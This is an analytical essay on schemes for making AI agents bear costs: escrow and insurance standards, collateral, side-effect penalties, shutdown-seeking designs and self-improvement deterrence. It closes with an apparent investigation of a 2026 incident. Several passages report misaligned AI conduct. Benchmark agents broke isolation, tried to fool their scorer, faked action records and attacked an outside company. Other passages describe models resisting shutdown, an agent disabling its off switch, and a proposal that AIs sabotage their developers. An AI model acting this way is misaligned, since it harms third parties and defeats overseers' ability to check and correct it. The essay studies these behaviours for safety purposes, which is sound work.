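*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for handling the money when a customer hires somebody else's AI agent. If the agent makes a slide deck, the customer can lose only the fee, so a third party holds the fee in escrow until the work passes a check. An agent that exchanges currency has to control the customer's money before anyone can check the result. For these jobs, the standard adds a deposit (collateral) from the operator and an underwriter, which takes on the risk in return for a premium.

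The paper's running example is a customer who wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars:

1. The customer offers a fee of $0.50, the operator asks for $2, and they agree on $2. Both sign the terms, including the deadline and the test for success. Every later step refers to a hash of the agreement, so neither side can substitute different terms.
2. The customer puts the $2 in escrow.
3. The underwriter asks for a $0.20 premium from the customer and $1 of collateral from the operator.
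4. Both pay, and the cover begins. If either refuses, the job can continue only if a person on the customer's side signs a statement accepting the whole risk.
5. The customer or the underwriter approves the release of the $10. If the customer's own AI assistant placed the order, the assistant must approve too.
6. The agent makes the exchange and submits evidence, such as a bank receipt.
7. An evaluator compares the evidence with the agreement. If the job passes, the operator receives the fee and gets its collateral back.

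In the paper, the exchange succeeds. Suppose instead that the agent sends the $10 to the wrong account, nobody can recover it, and the policy covers the full amount. The evaluator marks the job as failed, and the customer gets the $2 fee back and files a claim. The underwriter pays the customer $10 and keeps the operator's $1 to offset part of the cost.

| | Exchange succeeds | The $10 is lost |
|---|---|---|
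| Customer | Pays $2.20 for the service | Loses $0.20 |
| Operator | Earns $2 | Loses $1 |
| Underwriter | Earns $0.20 | Loses $8.80 |

On these terms, the underwriter breaks even if about 2.2% of such jobs fail. The collateral would do little to deter theft, because an operator that kept the $10 would forfeit $1 and end up with $9, compared with $2 for honest work. The operator would be deterred only if it had a reputation to protect or faced an underwriter willing to pursue it.

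### Five thousand simulated jobs

Hua and colleagues tested the standard in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. The customers, operators and underwriter followed simple rules with some randomness, and no AI agents took part. The typical job involved about $55, and the average chance of losing all of it was 15%.

For a job involving an amount *M* with a chance of failure *p*, the underwriter asks for

collateral = *cM*

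premium = *p*(1 − *c*)*M* × (1 + loading)

The loading pays for the underwriter's costs and profit. The share *c* rises from near zero for safe jobs to near one for risky ones. In one tested setting, *c* is 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*p* − 0.2))). The table applies that setting, without loading, to a $10,000 currency exchange. Lichtenberg (2026) used a failed job of that size to explain the standard in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*

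| Chance of failure | Collateral | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,824 | $409 |
| 20% | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| 40% | $8,808 | $477 |

The premium falls for the riskiest jobs because the collateral covers most of the loss. If the 5% job fails, the operator loses $1,824 and the underwriter loses $7,767.

With no loading, customers chose cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their losses were 61% lower than in a market without insurance. When the loading doubled the premium, they chose cover for only 12.6% of jobs, and their losses were 24% lower. Failures also fell by between 12% and 23%, because some operators refused to post collateral and their customers then canceled.

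The reductions in losses overstate the benefit of the insurance because the simulation counts a repaid loss as zero and ignores the premium the customer paid. Without loading (a markup for expenses and profit), premiums equal the underwriter's own losses on average, so customers as a group pay for those losses themselves. Insurance makes their costs more predictable, but the savings come from the operators' collateral and the canceled jobs.

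The simulation also shows how a bad underwriter could be popular. One that missed every risk charged no premium, so customers chose cover for 82% of jobs, and it finished about $67,000 in debt. Hua and colleagues argue that an underwriter needs some loading (a charge on top of expected losses) because one without it finished $1,412 in debt. That underwriter should break even on average under their formula, so the debt was probably bad luck in a single run. A real one would still need loading to pay its staff and build reserves.

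The paper describes pricing as the main obstacle and leaves open how to value harms such as defamation or lost privacy, how operators might game the collateral rules, and which disputes belong in court. The startup T54 Labs hosts the code, and its founder, Chandler Fang, told Lichtenberg that the paper was "the first step". The paper reports no real customers, underwriters or claims, so the standard is a prototype.

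### Permission tiers, computing bonds and stakes

Two other proposals try to place the loss on the agent. In Baxi (2026), *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, an agent's permissions depend on three audits, which test whether it obeys constraints when its instructions are compressed, whether it rejects invented facts, and how it handles ethical dilemmas under pressure. The agent's worst result sets its permission tier. The lowest working tier allows small, preapproved tasks, and the highest allows the agent to modify itself.

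An agent's certification score decays over time. At a rate of 1% a day, for example, an agent certified at 0.90 drops below a threshold of 0.80 after 12 days and must pass another audit to keep its tier. Failing a random audit lowers an agent's tier immediately. An agent can delegate a task only to another agent that qualifies for it, and the delegating agent remains liable for the result.

Baxi suggests enforcing this with compute bonds. The agent would deposit computing time or credits for running models, and forfeit them if it broke a contract or lost its tier. Computing time is a sensible deposit because an agent can't run without it, but the agent loses nothing if its operator buys more. Baxi leaves the details of the bonds to later work.

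Each tier also has a ceiling on the total penalties in the agent's current contracts, but not on the harm the agent can cause. An agent with a $1,000 ceiling could destroy a database worth $1 million, and its exposure under the formula would still be $1,000.

Baxi's theorem that the system becomes no less safe as it grows is wrong as stated. Baxi measures safety as the average robustness of the agents, weighted by their exposure. If the only agent scores 0.9 and a second with the same exposure joins with a score of 0.7, the average falls to 0.8.

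*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes "self-liability through stake," in which agents put up cryptocurrency to pay for any damage they cause. Agents with poor records would have to stake more. But the paper also describes machines as lacking intrinsic motivation and says an agent can't be "fined in any meaningful way," which is a good reason to doubt that losing a stake would deter one. Xu recommends relying on operators' liability at first and moving gradually to insurance and stakes, but doesn't specify what evidence would justify the move.

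Neither proposal has been put into practice. Baxi has run the three audits on existing models, but the economy built on those audits consists of definitions and proofs. Baxi calls for a simulation or pilot to test it.

### Whose money is it?

The Agentic Risk Standard uses the term "business agent" for whoever does the job, so it doesn't distinguish an AI agent from the company behind it. The distinction matters because a deposit deters only whoever stands to lose it.

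An operator with $1,824 at stake has a reason to supervise its agent, but the incentive is too weak because the operator bears only part of the loss. Suppose a precaution costing $100 would halve the 5% chance of losing $10,000. It would prevent $250 of expected loss but save the operator only about $46 in expected forfeited collateral. The customer's premium would also fall from $409 to $213, so the precaution is worthwhile for the operator if it can charge the customer a higher fee in return. As with the safety valve in the last section, this works only if the underwriter can verify the precaution.

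The agent itself may be indifferent to losing the deposit unless, for example, the operator instructs it to protect the money, developers train it to avoid such losses, or it needs the money for a later goal.

Charging the operator is probably enough for ordinary mistakes, because the operator can choose a better agent or restrict the one it has. Cases are harder when an agent does something its operator could not reasonably have foreseen.

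### Which copy should pay?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law will need to penalize agents directly in such cases. They compare the present situation to a legal system that could punish Walmart for a murder committed by an employee, but could not punish the employee. The employee knows the plan and can easily stop it, while the company may have had no way to find out. An agent likewise pursues goals that come from its training and prompts, and no person knows exactly what those goals are. Arbel and colleagues assume only that agents change their behavior when their incentives change, not that agents are conscious.

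A penalty works only if it falls on the agent whose goals led to the action. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both are happy as long as either succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her assets before a court can take them. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. The paper therefore distinguishes "thin" identity, which connects an action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out an agent with stable and coherent goals.

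Copies make thick identity difficult because the right penalty depends on whether they share a goal. Suppose an operator runs 50 copies of an agent, each with a $100 deposit. If the copies share a goal, one could break a rule to advance it by $1,000, and the group would lose only $100. Taking all 50 deposits would cost the group $5,000 and make the violation unprofitable. But if each copy cares only about its own customer's task, 49 of them would lose their deposits for something they didn't do and couldn't prevent. Each would also have less reason to behave well, since it might lose its deposit anyway.

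Nobody can reliably tell which of these cases applies to a given model. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Those models may treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves, or the wording may just have made the shutdown seem more important.

Arbel and colleagues try to avoid the question by proposing a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which identified humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold money and computing time, sign contracts, and be sued. An AI with the A-corp's master key could give other AIs narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. A court would take damages from the A-corp without having to work out which copy had acted. The AIs in charge would need the A-corp's resources to achieve their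 goals, so they would share control only with AIs they trusted to share those goals, and A-corps whose AIs chose badly would run out of money.

This assumes that the AIs want something the A-corp's money can still buy later. An agent that cares only about its current task may have no use for money left over afterward. Competition would also favor A-corps that keep their money, and an A-corp can do that by concealing harm just as well as by preventing it. The A-corp is so far only a proposal for new law.

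### The case against giving agents money

Some AI agents can already spend money without asking for approval, using cryptocurrency wallets provided by toolkits such as Coinbase's AgentKit. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes what can go wrong. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000. Unlike many bank payments, blockchain payments normally can't be reversed.

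In the main scenario, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract can keep attracting victims after somebody shuts the agent down, and it may be impossible to find out who launched it. An agent could also offer a bounty for a crime through a contract that pays automatically, so accomplices wouldn't have to trust the agent or even know it was an AI.

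Marino and Juels acknowledge several counterarguments. The companies behind some digital currencies can freeze funds, exchanges often check their customers' identities, and anyone can inspect payments on a public ledger. Humans already commit all these crimes. Marino and Juels respond that agents can operate at much greater scale and may cause harm their operators never intended. They call for research into spending limits, transfers that also need a human's signature, kill switches for the contracts agents create, and pre-release tests of how agents use cryptocurrency.

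Their objections apply to money that an agent can spend. A deposit can instead sit in an account the agent cannot access, so the agent could not lose it through a mistaken tip or a trick. But this creates a problem for the argument about A-corps, in which agents mind losing money because they can use it. An agent would have that reason to mind losing a locked deposit only if it expected to get the money back and spend it.

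Xu suggests a compromise in which an agent can buy computing time but not human labor, partly because an agent could hire a person to do what its own safety filters prevent. This limit would rule out bribes and bounties but still leave the agent with something to lose. However, the agent could also use computing time to run more copies of itself, so the operator would have to cap the balance.

### Proving that the agent failed

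Escrow and insurance both depend on a decision about whether the agent did its job. In *RAILS*, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) point out that neither mechanism produces that decision. Suppose an agent has permission to book travel and buys a nonrefundable flight for the wrong week. The airline is honest, the payment is valid, and the receipt is real, but the customer has a useless ticket. Somebody has to decide whether the agent did what the customer asked, who caused the mistake, and how much it cost.

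RAILS is a specification for reaching such decisions. Before the work starts, the parties agree on what counts as evidence and how strong it must be to justify a significant payment. Programs, language models or people then check the result and declare what evidence they relied on. The system weighs conclusions by the strength of their evidence and blocks any significant payment that rests on evidence below the agreed minimum. A decision becomes final only after the appeal period ends.

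This could prevent an operator from collecting its fee based only on its agent's own report, but it can't guarantee the right answer. An airline's records can prove which flight the agent booked, but not whether "next Friday" meant the 7th or the 14th. Appeals also keep the operator's collateral locked up for longer, which is hardest on small companies.

Under the Agentic Risk Standard, only the customer who ordered the job can file a claim. If an agent wipes a rental company's database, the people who lose their bookings would have to seek compensation some other way.

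### Pricing without a claims history

Insurers normally base premiums on past claims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead bases them on a record of the agent's steps, along with the customer, the task and the assets at risk. The same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a finance department, so charging every user of a product the same premium makes little sense.

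On a simulated portfolio, this approach cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per episode. A single price for everyone overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 and undercharged some financial customers by up to $55,000. But the group's own rules generated the losses, using much the same information as the prices, so the small error is weak evidence that the prices would match real claims. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels, which suggests the rules are reasonable. The underlying risk score did much less well on 5,000 recorded coding runs, where it ranked a dangerous run above a safe one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

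The group concludes that nobody can properly insure an agent that might do anything. An insurer needs the agent to have a defined role with limited permissions, so that it can compare one episode with another. Even then, the operator may switch to a new model version, which would make the old records a poor guide. Baxi's scheme deals with this by canceling an agent's certification whenever its model changes, but an insurer that did the same would repeatedly have to start again with little data.

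### Claims that arrive together

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10,000. If the losses are independent, claims average $1 million a year and will hardly ever exceed $1.3 million. Now suppose that all the customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a 1% chance a year of a faulty update that costs each of them $10,000. Claims still average $1 million a year, but most years have none and a bad year has $100 million, a total that grows with every added customer.

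Xu, Dai and colleagues prove that pooling can't remove this kind of risk. They suggest payout limits, exclusions, reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or government support. Limits and exclusions return the loss to customers, and government support passes it to taxpayers.

A single loss can also be larger than anyone's deposit. A customer who exchanges currency without borrowing can lose no more than they put in, but the damage from an agent with access to a hospital's records or a company's network has no such natural limit. The A-corp doesn't solve this, because its owners would normally lose only what they had invested. Courts could hold owners liable if they gave it far too little money, but those owners might also be unable to pay.

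An underwriter can protect itself by covering only agents whose permissions cap the damage. If it insures 10,000 agents, and each can move at most $10,000 a year without a person's approval and can do no other harm, the underwriter will never owe more than $100 million a year for unapproved transfers, even if all its risk estimates are wrong.

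## Costs written into the agent's own goals

A deposit doesn't deter an agent that has no use for the money. Some AI researchers have therefore tried to write a penalty into the agent's goal, so that a drastic action makes the agent do worse by its own standards. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer sets the reward and can subtract from it.

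### Penalizing side effects

A side effect is a change to the world that the task didn't require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. The broken vase is a side effect, but the broken eggs are part of the job. Nobody can list every vase in advance, so they subtract a general penalty for disturbing the world:

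reward = task reward − β × distance from the baseline

The baseline is the state of the world used for comparison, such as how things would be if the agent had done nothing. The number β sets how heavily a disturbance is penalized. Walking around the vase takes only a little longer, so a modest penalty is enough to make the robot do it. The robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so it accepts the penalty and breaks them.

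The designer also has to choose how to measure distance. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency*, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. A robot that wrecks a factory's machines becomes worse at making almost anything, so it has a reason to spare them even if nobody mentioned machines. In the slightly simpler form that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent's reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

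*R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*N*) × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing)|

*R* is the task reward, and the sum runs over *N* other goals, called auxiliary goals. *Q*ᵢ is the most the agent could expect to score on goal *i* from then on, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The 2019 version also divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, so that their units don't matter. The auxiliary goals need not relate to the task, and in the 2019 tests five random ones were enough.

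### A crate in a corner

Suppose a robot works on a grid of two rows and four columns:

| Robot | Crate | Goal | (empty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | (empty) | (empty) | (empty) |

The robot moves one square at a time and can push the crate but not pull it. It can walk straight to the goal in two moves, which pushes the crate permanently into the top right corner, or go around by the bottom row in four. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and each move subtracts 0.05, so without an added penalty the robot takes the short route, scoring 0.90 instead of 0.80.

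We now add two auxiliary goals: having the crate on its original square, and standing on the charger. A goal is worth 0.9ⁿ if the robot could achieve it in *n* more moves. The crate goal starts at 1. After one push, the robot would need five moves to get to the far side and push the crate back, so the goal is worth 0.59. After a second push, it is worth nothing. The table adds up the changes in value over each route.

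| | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Change in crate goal | 1.000 | 0 |
| Change in charger goal | 0.171 | 0.371 |
| Average of the two | 0.586 | 0.186 |
| Score with λ = 1 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

The robot now takes the detour. If λ is below 0.25, it still shoves the crate into the corner. If λ is above about 4.3, both routes score less than zero, so standing still scores best.

Krakovna and colleagues use a different measure, relative reachability, which is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world. On this grid the crate can never leave the top row, so there are 4 places for the crate and 7 for the robot, or 28 states. Before the final push the robot can reach all of them, and afterwards only the 7 with the crate in the corner. If the designer ignores how long each state takes to reach, that push has a penalty of 21/28, or 0.75, and every other move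 has none. This singles out the irreversible push better than AUP does, since AUP also penalizes the robot for walking away from its charger. But relative reachability has to be calculated over every pair of states, 784 even on this grid, whereas AUP needs only a few auxiliary goals.

The usual form of relative reachability counts only losses of ability, while AUP counts gains too. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent about to be switched off can do more if it disables the switch, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that.

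### What should the agent compare with?

Using the starting state as the baseline can make an agent interfere with events around it. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent took the dish off the belt.

Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted fixes this but creates another problem. In a second simulation, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it broke. The vase breaks in the world without the agent, so it counts as a disturbance for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

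The remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is then penalized for the rescue only once, and the intact vase becomes part of the next baseline. But some harm takes longer than a step to appear, so the agent also has to simulate what would happen later. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can disable its off switch two steps before a shutdown. With the discount rate from their tests, being switched on forever is worth 250, and being switched on for one step less is worth 249. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore calculates a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, when the real difference is 250.

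Five small tests measured whether an agent would avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Design | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
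| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Relative reachability did worse here mainly because this version used the never-acted baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests with their choices. The table is therefore better evidence about baselines than about distance measures.

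Comparing an action with doing nothing for one step can also miss harm when doing nothing is itself harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but somebody has to define the equivalent for every job. In Chen's risk reserve, the parties agree on the baseline action by contract and list the outside systems that count, such as ledgers and production databases.

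### From toy grids to language models

In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested AUP on SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which an agent earns points for building or removing patterns of cells. Damage to green patterns did not affect the score and counted as a side effect. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. In the easiest building task, AUP cut side effects to 28% of the level caused by an agent trained without a penalty. The figure was 39% in a building task where new cells appeared at random, 63% in one with more green cells to damage, and about 75% in a removal task. AUP earned at least as much reward as the agent without a penalty in three of the four tasks.

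The agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on, so they might do worse elsewhere. With a heavy enough penalty, the agent stopped moving, like the robot with λ above 4.3. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a similar collapse in a language model, although its penalties were for faults such as repetition. The combined penalties outweighed the rewards, and the model learned to copy its prompt because that was the safest output. The developers had to cut the penalties by 60% to 75%.

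AUP is hard to apply directly to a language-model agent because nobody can calculate how well it could achieve every other goal after each action. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use scores from weaker AI models instead. For each action the agent proposes, the program adds up how differently these overseers score it from a safe fallback. It then picks the action with the highest

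usefulness − λ × total difference

and adjusts λ after seeing the result. If the target is harm in 10% of steps and the adjustment rate is 0.1, a harmful step raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in ten does harm.

In a text adventure annotated for ethical violations, an agent with no penalty had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average score of 54.0. With a 10% target, the rate was 10.9% and the score was 49.0. The method also stayed close to its targets in a coding test. But it controls only the long-run average, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this makes it less suited to rare catastrophes. It also doesn't make the agent itself care about the cost, because a separate program applies the penalty when choosing among the agent's proposals.

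Training can change the agent itself. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small language models on simulated office tools, with rules such as asking for confirmation before anything irreversible. On one set of tests, an untrained model deleted or sent something 94 times without confirmation. Showing the models good examples helped a great deal, but further training against bad actions brought no further improvement. The models were only partly as careful with tools they had never seen, because a model that had not seen labels describing each tool's effects learned to associate confirmation with the tools' names.

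Other recent work measures side effects without penalizing them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) avoids having to choose a baseline by listing the changes each task permits and counting every other change as a side effect. Across 11 language models, 15.2% of runs on office tasks included an unauthorized change. The gap between completing a task and completing it without harm is much wider in *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), where leading coding agents averaged 95.1% on task accuracy but finished without causing harm only 37.0% of the time. A list of permitted changes is practical for a benchmark, but an operator would have to write a new one for each job.

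### Acting through a second agent

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options, not those of the people it affects. An agent could exploit this by building a helper.

Suppose that if the agent does nothing, its auxiliary goals are worth 0.6 on average. It builds a helper, a second agent, to finish the task by any means. If the helper obeys it, the agent can do more, so the average rises to 0.9 and AUP penalizes the increase of 0.3. (Relative reachability might impose no penalty, since the agent has lost no ability.) But the agent could build a helper that ignores its orders and hinders it just enough to hold the average at 0.6. The penalty is then zero, however much the helper changes the rest of the world.

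The agent isn't penalized for the helper's later damage, either. Once the helper is running, doing nothing for one step means leaving it to work, so the baseline includes its damage. Turner and colleagues intended this baseline to allow for the reactions of other agents, such as people, but the formula doesn't distinguish a helper the agent built from a bystander. None of their five tests gave the agent a chance to build a helper.

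A designer could penalize changes in what the agent and its helpers could do together, but that requires knowing which programs are its helpers. Returning to the never-acted baseline would keep counting earlier damage, but only damage that affects the agent's own abilities, and it would bring back offsetting. A limit on the agent's use of helpers is more dependable. The operator can forbid the agent to start other agents, or make it share its own budget with them, as CapLease does when an agent delegates a job.

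### Agents that want to be switched off

A more radical idea is to make shutdown the agent's main goal. Most goals give an agent a reason to stay on, since it can't pursue them once it has been switched off. An agent with shutdown as its main goal would use any drastic new power to reach the switch, and then couldn't use that power for anything else. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed a version in which the agent can also earn access to the switch by completing tasks.

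Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* describes how this might be set up. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, with the off switch between them, and talks to people through a narrow interface. Developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can but deliberately leave weaknesses in the inner one, so that an agent with any worrying ability can get out of it. For example, they could set up a website that shuts the agent down the first time it visits. An agent that gained unrestricted access to the web could then immediately achieve its main goal of being shut down. An agent that can't get out pursues its secondary goal of being helpful.

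Conitzer shows that developers would never create a dangerous AI if, for every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level that meets four conditions:

- An AI at or above that lower level can get out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers finish testing an AI between the two levels before trying anything stronger.
- That AI immediately gets out and presses the button.
- Developers then stop building stronger AIs.

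The proof is that developers would test an AI that switches itself off before they reached the dangerous level, and they would stop there. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong." Abilities might jump past the intermediate level, and a company whose product keeps switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and continue. People might also come to depend on an AI that takes years to escape the inner sandbox.

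The agent could also do great harm in getting itself shut down. Conitzer worries that it might blow up the world, or first create other AIs to make sure it stays off. It might also misbehave so that operators shut it down. If they switch it off 90% of the time after good work and 99% of the time after a credible threat, making threats is the better strategy, and the usual response to misconduct rewards the agent. In the deterrence condition, *V* is negative for this agent because it wants to lose its future authority.

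One reply is to define the goal as pressing the button and thereby shutting down, a wording that Conitzer suggests for a related problem. The agent would then not achieve its goal if alarmed staff unplugged it. It could still threaten people until they gave it the button, so the ways to shut down that designers provide have to be easier than manipulating anyone. Conitzer proposes puzzles about other people's thinking, which an agent could solve before it became good at manipulation. But designers would have to judge whether such puzzles would work, and they would have to judge correctly for every dangerous ability.

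### When a stronger successor is the threat

Some drastic actions may carry a cost to the AI without designers adding one. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that an AI might refuse to improve itself because it might not be able to control the more capable AI that results. People worry about building AI for the same reason. Many arguments about AI risk assume instead that a capable AI would improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

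In Gans's economic model, a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one, so an AI whose only goal is paperclips could seize more resources by gaining power. But Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialized AIs, and that gaining power requires one that specializes in power. That specialist would become stronger than the original AI and use all the resources to gain still more power. The original AI would get no paperclips, so it does better by leaving the specialist off. It would still switch on AIs that specialize in research, because they can't take its resources.

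*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without those assumptions. Suppose an AI trained to make paperclips by bending wire has come to value the bending. It trains a stronger successor on the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but by the original's values it wastes metal that could have been bent, and it might destroy the original to get more metal. Salib cites a real case of such a mismatch, in which an AI rewarded for opening chests learned to value collecting keys and kept collecting them when it had more than it could use.

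Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities. Salib expected it to recognize the danger before it could improve itself, and to improve itself before it could make a successor share its goals. Most people could understand the danger, few could build better AI, and nobody had solved how to align it. Salib therefore predicted that progress would plateau at roughly human level, at least if the choice were left to the AIs.

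This deterrent weakens as the improvement grows. Suppose an AI can make 100 paperclips, and a successor would make 150 but might pursue something else and make none. The AI should refuse the improvement if the chance of this outcome is above one in three. If the successor would make 1,000, the AI should refuse only if the chance is above 90%. An AI that expects an enormous gain might therefore accept a very large risk.

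The argument fails in several situations:

- The AI can give a successor its own goals, or keep them while it changes itself. Gans leaves open whether an AI could do the latter.
- It doesn't recognize the danger, or cares only about a task that will be over before a successor could interfere.
- It improves only its hardware and keeps the same goals. Salib thinks that even running much faster might change its priorities.
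- It doesn't mind which AI achieves the goal, so a successor that shares the goal is not a rival.
- Somebody else builds the successor anyway.

Salib suggests that a few capable AIs could agree not to improve themselves, and might also stop humans from building stronger ones by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. That could slow a dangerous race, but it would also mean that an AI was sabotaging its developers, so an operator shouldn't count an AI's fear of stronger AIs as a safety feature.

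### Do agents that share the aim avoid loopholes?

A general objection to these designs is that an agent will search for a way around a cost it sees as an obstacle, while an agent that shares the designer's aim will not. The rescued vase supports the first part. The agent put the vase back on the belt because doing so raised the number it had learned to maximize, and it did this without breaking any rule or tampering with its penalty. A more capable agent would search more widely and might find the helper that holds its abilities steady.

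Putting the penalty inside the goal doesn't prevent this, because the penalty is only a proxy for what the designer cares about. The AUP penalty doesn't refer to vases. An agent that cared about the vase would have left it on the floor under any of the baselines.

The second part of the objection is less convincing. An agent that wants to be shut down has the aim its designer gave it, but it may still threaten people to make them shut it down. An agent that shares the aim has no reason to resist it, but it also has to care about the means it uses.

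Designers can remove an agent's resistance to updates in at least some cases. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that any goal that places no value on its own preservation can be converted into one that leads an agent to accept updates. The agent still achieves the original goal just as well, provided that the conversion affects the world only by changing the chance that the goal is preserved. However, the theorem is about a goal the agent already has. A designer still has to train the agent to have that goal, and the key collector learned a goal close to the intended one that led to different behavior only in a new setting.

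## Whether capable agents accept or avoid the cost

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks when hundreds of them attacked an outside company. The agents believed they would lose their scores if they cheated, some risked their own tasks to help others, and investigators later had access to the agents' reasoning. The incident therefore offers unusually detailed evidence of how capable agents treat costs, although nobody planned it as an experiment.

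### The July 2026 incident

The main account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

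The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI would score their work so that they could fool the scoring program. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help the other agents.

The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. Even so, of the 533 that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. METR describes one agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept going but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

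OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They warn that the model made mistakes and often adopted the agents' viewpoint. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the classification of motives.

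### A penalty that encouraged concealment

The instructions warned that an agent would fail if it cheated by using anything other than the specified flaw. But ExploitGym's developers estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs were impossible to break into with the specified flaw. An agent given one of these programs would fail if it worked honestly, so the threat of failure gave it no reason to be honest.

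The deterrence condition in the first section leads to the same conclusion. With no deposit or future authority at stake, cheating is still worthwhile if the charge only takes away the gain, unless *p*, the chance of detection, is 1.

The agents soon found a forbidden way to produce correct answers. But they believed the scorer would read the records of their actions and reject those answers, so they looked for ways to hide what they had done. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in altering their records. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell. In the notation above, these agents were trying to lower *p*.

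According to METR, OpenAI was not running any such check, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they had. The imaginary penalty discouraged the simplest form of cheating, but it also prompted hundreds of agents to search for a way around it, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

One remedy is to give an agent partial credit, such as half marks, for correctly reporting that its task is impossible. An agent that cared only about its marks would then do better to report the problem than to cheat whenever the chance of detection was above one half.

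### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent running them. Coordinating agents looked for volunteers with little computing budget left. They also pressured agents that had already seen a forbidden answer and expected to fail because of it. One such agent still had a very large budget and hesitated to give it up, but eventually reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

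The agents took these costs into account. One estimated that its experiment had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its own task, so it dropped the idea. When another agent's run ended for good during an experiment, the others warned each other not to repeat it and became much more cautious.

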